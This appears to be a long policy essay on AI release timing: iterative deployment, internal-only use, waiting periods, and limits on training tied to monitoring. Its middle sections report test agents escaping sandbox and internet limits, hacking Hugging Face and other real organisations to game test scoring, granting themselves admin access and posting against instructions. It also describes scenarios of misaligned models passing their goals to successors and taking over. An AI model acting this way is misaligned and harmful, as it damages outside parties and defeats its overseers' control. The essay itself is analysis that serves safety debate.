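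Feedback from users makes models more capable as well as safer. Brockman said in a 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI needed to see its technology in real use to develop it further. If so, a developer that releases early may speed up the progress that its own safety work has to keep up with.

### Small steps and sudden jumps

As before, *C* is the capability of the new model, *C*₀ that of the last public model and *P* social preparedness. Frequent releases keep the step *C* − *C*₀ small, but they do not directly affect the gap *C* − *P*, so a company can take many small steps and still leave society further behind each year. Iterative deployment helps with that gap only if preparedness grows faster because people have the models.

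Small steps in capability may also lead to large steps in harm. Suppose a cyberattack has ten stages and fails if the model fails at any of them. A model that succeeds at each stage 80% of the time completes the attack in about 11% of attempts. At 90% per stage it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. A modest improvement on a test of single stages can therefore triple the number of successful attacks.

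In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects to OpenAI's premise because he thinks AI has already had discontinuous moments and will have more. OpenAI's view of the future partly matches his. In 2023 the company expected that an AI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, even if the transition started slowly.

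Intermediate releases can still help when capabilities jump suddenly. In the ten-stage example, defenders who face the 80% model see a few successful attacks and many failed ones before they face anything worse. If the developer skips that release and goes straight to the 99% model, they get no such warning. But the warning is useful only if defenders have time to act on it before the next release. Two months may be enough for a team that patches software weekly, but not for a hospital that replaces its computers every ten years.

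### Preparing for what people have seen

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* sympathetically restates a related argument, that people can work better on the technical problem of alignment, and on political problems such as unemployment, when they have concrete AIs to think about. Concrete systems also help get officials' attention, since few will spend money on a danger they know only from forecasts.

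OpenAI moved 25% of its production engineers to security work after the Hugging Face break-in, Brockman said, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI had published a framework for dangerous capabilities years before and employed people to foresee such problems, but it made that change only after something went wrong.

This supports the claim that people react to events more than to predictions. It doesn't show that the event has to be a release, because the model was unreleased and the preparation followed an accident. Demonstrations for officials and candid incident reports could also prompt some preparation. They are probably less effective for ordinary people, who are unlikely to read an incident report and may learn what a chatbot can do only when a colleague or a child starts using one.

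### Benefits and access

OpenAI's remaining argument is that people who can't use a model lose its benefits, while a company that keeps it gains an advantage over them. This would apply even if release taught nobody anything. In October 2026 Altman said that people might be "shut out" of the power, benefits and control over the future that they should have (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). He rejected the idea that a few firms should have almost exclusive control of the strongest models in the name of safety (ynet, *דברים רעים יקרו, צריך להשלים עם זה*).

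Users lose some benefit when a release is delayed, but less than the new model's full value, because they still have the previous one. They lose only the improvement, for the length of the delay. If the old model saves a firm 10 hours of work a week and the new one would save 12, the firm loses about 26 hours over a three-month delay. The loss is much larger for someone who needs what the older model can't do, such as a researcher stuck on a problem that only the new one can solve.

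The argument about power is stronger, particularly because the harm grows with every model a company keeps to itself. But release gives people only limited control over the model. Customers use it on OpenAI's servers and under OpenAI's rules, and the company can change or withdraw it. OpenAI would give up that control only by releasing the weights, and in its 2025 post it cautioned that anyone sharing weights should consider how a malicious party might modify the model.

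Iterative deployment does not by itself close the gap between internal and public models, because a firm can release often and still keep its best model for its own research. The model that OpenAI's staff were using in 2026 had disproved a mathematical conjecture about two months before the company described the model's failures, and even then only insiders had access to it.

OpenAI recognises that concern about power is a reason both to widen access to AI and to limit it. *Introducing AI Futures* says that individuals need broad access to the tools they depend on, but also that the balance of power would be wrong if any individual could easily cause great harm to thousands or millions of people. This does not settle the hardest cases, where the same cyber tool can protect a small charity or attack one. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's cyber abilities show that it sometimes gives the danger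 more weight than equal access.

### If adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a similar position from a very different forecast. OpenAI expects AI to transform the world within years, but in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect the transformation to take decades.

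Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of an AI method, the development of products that use it, and adoption, in which people and institutions change how they work. Factories got little from electric motors until they had changed their layouts and retrained their workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators want evidence.

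On this view, a model's impact comes after its release. A hospital that could buy a model today may need years to trust it with decisions, and it can learn about the model's faults during those years. Since most of the time society has to adapt comes after release, delaying the release by a few months adds little to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, than restrict who has the models. They point out that a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the deception may lie in a link that somebody adds later. Defences are therefore better placed in email filters and browsers, where they also work against messages that people write by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restriction concentrates power in a few companies and leaves society with a defence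 that a single leak would defeat.

The argument that slow adoption offers protection is persuasive for hospitals, but less so for attackers, who don't need a regulator's approval or a new factory layout. Claude Code became generally available in May 2025, and Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that used it four months later. A criminal group can adopt a tool while its victims are still budgeting for one. AI companies also adopt AI quickly, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection against a model that causes harm inside the company that made it.

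If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, a short delay also does less harm. A firm that will need five years to reorganise around AI can spend the next three months training its staff on the model it already has. Slow adoption makes both the danger of an early release and the harm from a short delay look smaller, so it doesn't clearly favour either policy.

### Which harms leave time for a correction

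The main objection to iterative deployment is that it works only if people can survive and correct the mistakes. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it with the model and fix the cause before too many people suffer. The GPT-4o update came fairly close to meeting these conditions. A pandemic that started with a chatbot's advice would not, because withdrawing the model wouldn't stop the virus from spreading.

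The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, a developer should wait to build it until someone knows how to avoid that. OpenAI responds to the same uncertainty by moving forward and learning on the way. MIRI objects that nobody would be left to apply the lesson after an extinction.

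OpenAI doesn't really dispute the logic. Altman says he would accept "bounded risks" that people understand in exchange for benefits and liberty, but not catastrophic ones, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. His example of a catastrophic risk is a serious loss of control to AI, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also argues that studying safety empirically can help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. Evidence from weaker models could help people decide when to stop, which is a fair reply to MIRI as long as weaker models fail in the same ways as stronger ones. However, OpenAI's 2025 post called such lessons useful but "not definitive" for future systems.

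So the dispute is about which harms are bounded. Adam Carlson, a pollster, complained that Altman talked about accepting bad things without specifying them, according to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026). This is slightly unfair, because Altman did mention scams, misuse and major hacks, and said he wouldn't give up the benefits of AI to reduce them to zero. But a major hack can do far more harm than a scam. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A hack that shut down a country's hospitals for a week might fall below that threshold and still do harm that few of the patients would call bounded.

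A company can also change which harms it is willing to learn about after release. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now handles it partly by investigating misuse of its products, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In effect, this treats persuasion as a harm one can learn about after release. That may be right for a single propaganda campaign, where investigators can find the accounts and close them. It's less clearly right for a gradual change in what millions of people believe, because no single conversation would look alarming. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported.

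The difficult cases are harms that look small, visible and reversible when a developer decides whether to release a model. Before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update, a few testers thought the model's tone was slightly off, and nothing in the company's tests suggested a danger to anyone's health. A developer that distinguishes between harms it can learn from and harms it must prevent has to do so before release, using the same tests whose shortcomings iterative deployment is supposed to make up for.

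## The case against holding back release while training continues

Both of the policies described so far concern when the public should get a new model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, published on an AI Futures Project blog around the end of June 2026, starts from the worry that by the time the public gets a model, the company has already made the more important decision to use it for its own research. A company that withholds a model for six months while using it to build better ones may be protecting the public from the less dangerous model. The author holds this view tentatively and could easily change their mind.

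### Why a check at release may come too late

The argument begins with a company that has an unreleased model capable of doing AI research by itself. The company uses it to develop a more capable model, called AI++, and then releases AI++. If AI++ is able and inclined to take over, it does so. If not, the company uses AI++ for its own research and the cycle starts again.

The takeover in this account follows a release, but the author thinks it would be a mistake to respond by testing each model just before release and waiting until it passes, because the goals of AI++ depend on the goals of the model that developed it. A model that did all of a company's research would write the training tasks, grade the results and interpret the safety tests. If it had goals its developers didn't intend, or served only a few people, it would be well placed to build a successor with the same fault.

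If a company delays releases but keeps training, it can build several generations of models before outsiders see the first. Suppose each model takes three months to build its successor, and the public gets every model six months late. When the public receives model A, the company has already used A to build B, and B to build C. If an outside researcher then finds that A sabotages safety work, the company has to distrust B and C as well. If research speeds up until each model needs only a month, the company will have built six later models by the time it releases A.

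The author takes an example from AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the scenario, a misaligned model named Agent-4 fully automates its company's research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which is also misaligned. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One of Agent-5's descendants kills off humanity in 2030, and inspecting that last model would have come far too late. The scenario makes the argument easier to picture but no more likely to be true.

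A company could reply that it will never release a model capable of taking over. This policy would leave some room for error, since a model needs more capability to take over from inside a company than from public deployment. The author doubts that anyone could keep to it. Such a model might fake good behaviour in tests or manoeuvre politically for its own release. Competition would make its abilities hard to forgo, and it could escape or be stolen.

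These are fair points, but several also count against a check before internal use, since a model that can fool one set of testers can probably fool another. Checking earlier still helps, because the model is weaker then and less likely to fool the testers.

The strength of the argument also depends heavily on how much of the research AI does. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, noted that Google had used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, and that Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. But writing code to a researcher's specification gives a model much less influence over its successor than deciding what to train it on. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) that none of its three new models reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The argument is about models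 that can run the research, so it applies only weakly to models that help with it.

### Secrecy inside the company

Outsiders may not know that a withheld model exists. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a companion to AI 2027, guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appears. By default, only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know what the newest systems could do. In AI 2027, nobody acts effectively, partly because only the leading company and a few senior officials see research accelerating, while everyone else judges AI by public models that are months behind.

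Stix and colleagues explain why a company might hold back releases while it continues training even if it had no safety concerns. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company. A company that automates their work gets further ahead, and its better models then automate more of the work. Selling access to those models might help competitors catch up, so the company has a reason to cut back external releases, which would look much like caution to outsiders.

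The same report describes two ways internal use could go badly wrong. A company might assign its research to a model without knowing that the model was scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals, and the model could gather access and resources as it worked. Or the model might do what its owners asked, and a small group could accumulate economic and political power before any democratic institution noticed.

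METR had warned in January 2025 that employees might misuse an internal model for ideological or practical reasons, and that thieves might take it. Holding a model back doesn't remove the risk of theft, because an unreleased model can still be stolen. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by switching off their access, but the trained weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Acharya and Delaney argue that the industry's security is probably too weak to stop nation-states from stealing them. They also describe "successor sabotage", in which an internal model corrupts the development of later ones. This is close to the mechanism that worries the AI Futures author.

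These researchers describe much the same problem as *Beware delaying public deployment*, but they don't recommend earlier release, and their proposals are all compatible with withholding a model from the public. Stix and colleagues want companies to test for scheming before internal use, limit which employees can use the strongest systems, and share critical information with selected government agencies. METR asks for capability tests before widespread internal use and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Acharya and Delaney want the US government to evaluate internal systems and help defend them.

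The AI Futures author worries that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act slow public release without restricting development, and that liability for harm would do the same. However, the law may also apply to models used only inside a company. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them, though a regulator would still have to adopt that interpretation.

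Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview tests whether a company will tell outsiders about a model they can't use. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company's own policy obliged it to publish an analysis of some internally deployed models within 30 days. Anthropic announced Mythos 42 days after internal use began. But according to the wording quoted in a thread by joanv, the policy covers an internal model only when Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic could say it hadn't yet determined this, so a self-imposed duty does little to guarantee disclosure.

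Once Anthropic announced the model, people outside the company paid attention. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) recalls someone in national security telling him that "no one cared about AI until Mythos". *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and that administration officials then signalled interest in clamping down on AI risks. So disclosure and limited access can get a government's attention without a public release. This is a weaker answer to the fear that companies will keep models secret, because Anthropic chose to announce its model, and a company that wanted to hide one wouldn't.

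### Misuse and rivals

The AI Futures author accepts that delay probably helps prevent misuse in the near term, once models pose a real risk of helping someone cause a catastrophe. Over roughly one to five years the effect is unclear, because releases also teach people about the risks and give more defenders better tools. The author thinks delay is likely, though not certain, to do harm in the longer run. The worst weapons may eventually come from technologies that superintelligent systems invent. If so, how well society has handled the whole transition will matter more than whether it patched particular programs in 2026.

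On this reasoning, the author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because it posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. That is a high bar for justifying a delay, since criminals could have used Mythos's hacking abilities to do enormous damage well short of a catastrophe. Anyone who also counts damage to hospitals and banks will value the delay more than the author does.

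The essay describes a form of delay that might limit misuse better than prompt release. A company would never release a model that advanced the public frontier, and defenders with private access would keep the largest possible advantage. The author thinks this would take a lot of discipline and lose the company a lot of revenue. It would also backfire if the public frontier later jumped anyway, because society would have had less practice.

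The help that public release gives rivals is a more serious problem, and the author calls it "plausibly the biggest downside" of release. Other companies can use a released model to automate their own research and can train their models on its outputs (distillation). Both bring dangerous systems closer and shrink the leader's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this harm, but doesn't estimate either.

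A smaller lead makes it harder for one company to dominate the others, which is one of the author's aims, but it also leaves a careful leader less time to spend on safety before a competitor overtakes it. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research, and the author suggests that such blocks might reduce this problem. They might, but they would also leave the company as the only one able to use its models for AI research, the ability that most worries the author. The public could use the models for everything else but would still be shut out of the research that determines how AI develops next.

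The author also allows that delaying release could help indirectly, by getting a company or government used to the idea of delaying development and internal use later. The author adds that people who support release delays for this reason should at least admit it to themselves.

### Harm before release in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability using agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, shared information, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials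 to the company's messaging platform.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most were never involved, and a few that saw the messages declined to join. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass impossible tasks.

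The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment and saw more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what they note in the text. Their work mostly covered 7 to 13 July, so it doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's account of the earlier warning signs.

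OpenAI says that in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that a second internal model, from the same family as Astra, gave itself administrator access in a separate test.

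Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) first called the stronger one a "pre-release model". A week later, it said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had deactivated and encrypted. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was launching just as the tests began. The research model drove the attack, but Sol's agents copied some private test data into a public dataset.

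Afterwards OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning in all tool-using reinforcement learning and tests with models at least as capable as Sol. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

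OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic said that the cases dated back as far as April and that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape in any of them.

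The most serious case involved Opus 4.7, according to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The model's fictional target shared a name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later simulated a different case, which had involved Mythos 5, and found that its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at rates it called concerning. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to know how they would act on a real network.

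The long-running OpenAI model described earlier is another such case, although the harm was much smaller. It posted publicly against its instructions before OpenAI paused access.

| Model | Who could use it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research prototype | OpenAI only; never meant for release | Drove the attack on Hugging Face |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Launched on 9 July, during the tests | Took part, and copied private test data into a public dataset |
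| OpenAI's long-running model | A limited group of OpenAI staff | Posted publicly against instructions |
| Opus 4.7 | The public, by early June | Reached a real company's database |
| Mythos 5 | Selected partners, from 9 June | Gained unauthorised access to real systems |
| Anthropic's research model | Anthropic only | Gained unauthorised access to real systems |

Axios reports that Anthropic's incidents happened during pre-deployment testing, so Opus 4.7 may not yet have been on sale when it attacked the company. But half of the models in the table were available to outsiders by the time the companies disclosed the incidents. The danger was not limited to secret models far ahead of the public ones.

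### Employees who doubt that release will ever be safe

An Axios report of 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), described a debate at both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal use only. Some people wanted to stop training new models altogether, while others thought the problems were fixable. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

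Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates but named none of them. Some of them work outside the two companies, and "many employees" could mean thirty people or a thousand. Anonymity is understandable when staff criticise their employer, but it prevents readers from judging who has worked with the models. Parts of the account fit the public record, including the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's decision two months earlier to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The claim that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write misleading versions of it depends more on the unnamed sources.

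Keeping models internal makes sense if the danger is that customers will misuse them, but much less sense if the danger is that nobody can control them, which is what several of the sources said. Internal research would then give the least controllable models access to company systems and a part in building their successors. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and mentioned the delay to pretraining. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

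Business Today's summary of the Axios report described a compromise in which companies offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics, without releasing the models' full capabilities. Researchers warned that internal testing and use would still carry risks. This would give the public some of the benefits, but it could make the gap between the models companies use internally and those available to the public permanent. If the staff are right about control, the AI Futures author wouldn't necessarily want these models released either. In a footnote, the author says a model too risky to deploy anywhere may also be too dangerous to train.

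### Would earlier release have prevented any of this?

An earlier release would probably have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. It happened while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, with the usual safeguards left off because they would have hidden what the models could do. A company that releases every model promptly needs the same tests and may have to run them more often. The attack is good evidence for the AI Futures claim that withholding a model doesn't make it harmless, but poor evidence for the claim that the public should have had the model sooner.

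Release might help indirectly, because companies build their best safeguards for models that customers use. After the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise the systems around it in this test by a factor of more than 100. If one agent in 20 would do so without them, a test with 20,000 agents would produce 1,000 attackers, and a hundredfold reduction would leave ten. OpenAI also concluded that its existing monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic said its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its own incidents. But a company can apply these protections to internal work without releasing anything.

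The strongest evidence for wider access comes from Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. Before OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack and begun to reconstruct it with open models that it ran itself. OpenAI later gave it access to models with stronger cyber abilities through a programme for trusted defenders. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took the incident as proof that every defender needs broad access to AI. Hugging Face would have been better off with the stronger models before the attack. However, a limited release could have provided them, and a full public release would have given the same tools to human attackers.

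Release reveals problems more dependably. People learned about this attack because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. Anthropic then found incidents up to three months old. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, the public might have heard much less, and Anthropic might not have looked.

Outsiders can learn how a model fails without its public release, but only if someone can insist on getting that information. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators with real access could learn more about an unreleased model's failures than millions of customers would, but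 a company can more easily turn away investigators than customers.

None of these incidents tests the claim that a misaligned model will pass on its goals to its successor. OpenAI thinks that training which rewarded cheating may have contributed to the attack, and it hasn't reported that an earlier model planted the behaviour. If models do pass on their goals, releasing a model on the day the company starts using it for research won't prevent this, because outsiders would start looking for faults only as the model started building its successor.

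In another footnote, the AI Futures author makes a proposal that does address this: once models can fully or nearly automate AI research, companies should release them to the public before using them for that research. People would then find some of the faults in settings where less is at stake. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview gives this some support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour review, in monitored internal use. A month of ordinary use would probably have caught more than that review did.

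But those were Anthropic's own staff, so their experience supports some kind of trial period but doesn't show that the public has to take part. Ordinary customers might also miss faults that appear only when a model works for days with access to a company's research systems. For a model like Mythos, releasing first would expose the public to its hacking abilities before anyone had studied them closely. Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids that exposure but gives outsiders no chance to find faults.

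Competition makes the proposal even harder to carry out. If a company released a model and then waited a month before using it for its own research, every rival would get a month of research help that the company did not. A company seems unlikely to do that alone unless its blocks on research use worked very well or its rivals had agreed to wait too.

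## The case for slowing training as well as release

People who want slower training argue that waiting to release a model helps only if capability doesn't grow too fast in the meantime. In the earlier example, with equal weight on the size of the step, a six-month delay would have lowered the risk only if capability had grown less than half as fast as preparedness. AI companies can't do much to make hospitals and governments prepare faster, but they decide how quickly they train better models. A company that waits alone lets its rivals get ahead, so people who want slower training usually want laws or agreements as well.

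### What the extra time is for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. More time would also allow public debate about how to use AI, but most of his argument is about safety research.

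Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was his worry about what the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have done with greater abilities. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He offered no calculation to support this.

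He also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. Six days later Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta had reported a similar breach by its Muse model in August.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Altman agreed companies needed to pace frontier AI development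 and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks.

None of this meant halting training. Frontier companies had already signed a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) called "pacing" the milder term and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, set out five principles for legislation. Besides the risk assessments and blocking power described earlier, he wants government agencies, or testers they license, to examine every frontier model. He would also require evaluators with employee-like access. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human involvement. The fifth principle is pacing the frontier. In the wording Lifland quotes, this includes blocking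 models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

The speed limit is the most specific of these. Amodei proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. He thinks a ban on all use of AI in AI research would make little sense, because companies have for years used it for mundane tasks such as writing code to filter data. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

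Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that the assessments and audits would have any force. In his December review of the essay, he writes that a company could easily produce one risk report to satisfy the law and a different one for its own use. He accuses Anthropic of already doing this under California's SB 53.

Lifland supports the first three principles but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than set capability thresholds. He expects that any decision to block a model would involve a contested judgement, because the science of risk assessment is immature. A cap on computing power would probably need fewer such judgements.

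### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic postponed pretraining until January mainly to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz reported that Amodei said the company had acted proactively, not in response to a security incident or a credible concern of one. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

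Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes how Anthropic was using the delay. It had moved dozens of people from training and related teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was shifting well over 100 to those areas. It had set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, replaced some outside software with its own, and reviewed its training data. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number means little without knowing how serious the issues were. Smaller-scale research continued.

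During the 14-day wait, staff can use a new model for safety and security work as soon as the company approves it for internal use, but capability research has to rely on older models. This is probably the most attractive feature of a waiting period, because it slows capability research without slowing safety research.

Press accounts differ on how many public releases Anthropic postponed. Scripps News described a pause in the general release of new advanced models and said Amodei had written of "costly delays". Business Today and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that the company had postponed only some models. This second account fits the company's recent record better. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay.

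Anthropic was holding the postponed models back until it could detect and prevent misuse more reliably, the same policy it followed with Mythos Preview. This was a slowdown because it also included a later start to pretraining and the 14-day wait.

### How a waiting period slows research

Suppose each new model requires as much research as a company's staff could do in 12 months without AI. Model A doubles their speed, so they finish model B in six months. Each new model doubles the speed again, so research goes 4 times as fast with B as without AI, 8 times with C and 16 times with D. With no waiting period, the company finishes C three months after B, D six weeks after C, and E about three weeks after D.

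With a 60-day wait, the researchers have to keep using A for two months after they finish B. In that time they do 4 of the 12 months' work. They then do the other 8 in two months with B, so C takes four months instead of three. The two-month wait delays C by only one month, because research continues with the older model.

If a new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of length *w* delays the next model by *w*(1 − 1/*k*), as long as the researchers don't finish it before the wait ends. The table gives the months needed for each model, counting 14 days as half a month.

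| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3.25 | 4 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| E | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total | 11.25 | 12 | 14 |

A 60-day wait has the largest proportional effect when research is fastest. It makes C take a third longer but doubles the time needed for E. By then the researchers can finish E with C's help before the wait on D ends, so D does not help build E. People also get six weeks to study D before they have to deal with E. Research still accelerates, and each model takes less time than the one before.

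The AI Futures Project's much more detailed model also gives modest delays. Lifland assumes that the 60 to 90 day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Under these assumptions, the rule delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout, the white-collar milestone would come about four weeks later. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

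If they are roughly right, even the law Amodei proposes would provide only a fraction of the extra year or two he wants. The rest would have to come from a longer waiting period or the government's power to block models.

### Limits that depend on monitoring

A waiting period ends on a fixed day, whether or not anyone has learned enough about the model. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he gives the example of developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants companies to agree, before anyone uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to attack their safety cases.

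Pachocki worries that AI may soon make rapid discoveries about pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a newer model suddenly began solving one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. AI would also speed up work on alignment and monitoring, but he thinks that work probably wouldn't keep pace. He also expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, which makes tests of their alignment less reliable.

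He would base the limits partly on perplexity, since better prediction in pretraining has repeatedly brought abilities that nobody planned. Perplexity also measures the result regardless of how much of the research AI did. He admits that companies use different test data, that the number doesn't correspond to any particular danger, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable value. Perplexity also leaves out improvements from post-training.

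That omission is serious. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that by this measure GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, wasn't sure that perplexity was the right metric for pacing but preferred it to computing power, because companies keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing power.

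Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would take effect, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* pointed out. The milestone also needs more detail, because if companies could declare a new monitor good enough by their own standards, they could end the limit whenever they wanted.

### Pauses after incidents and pauses by rule

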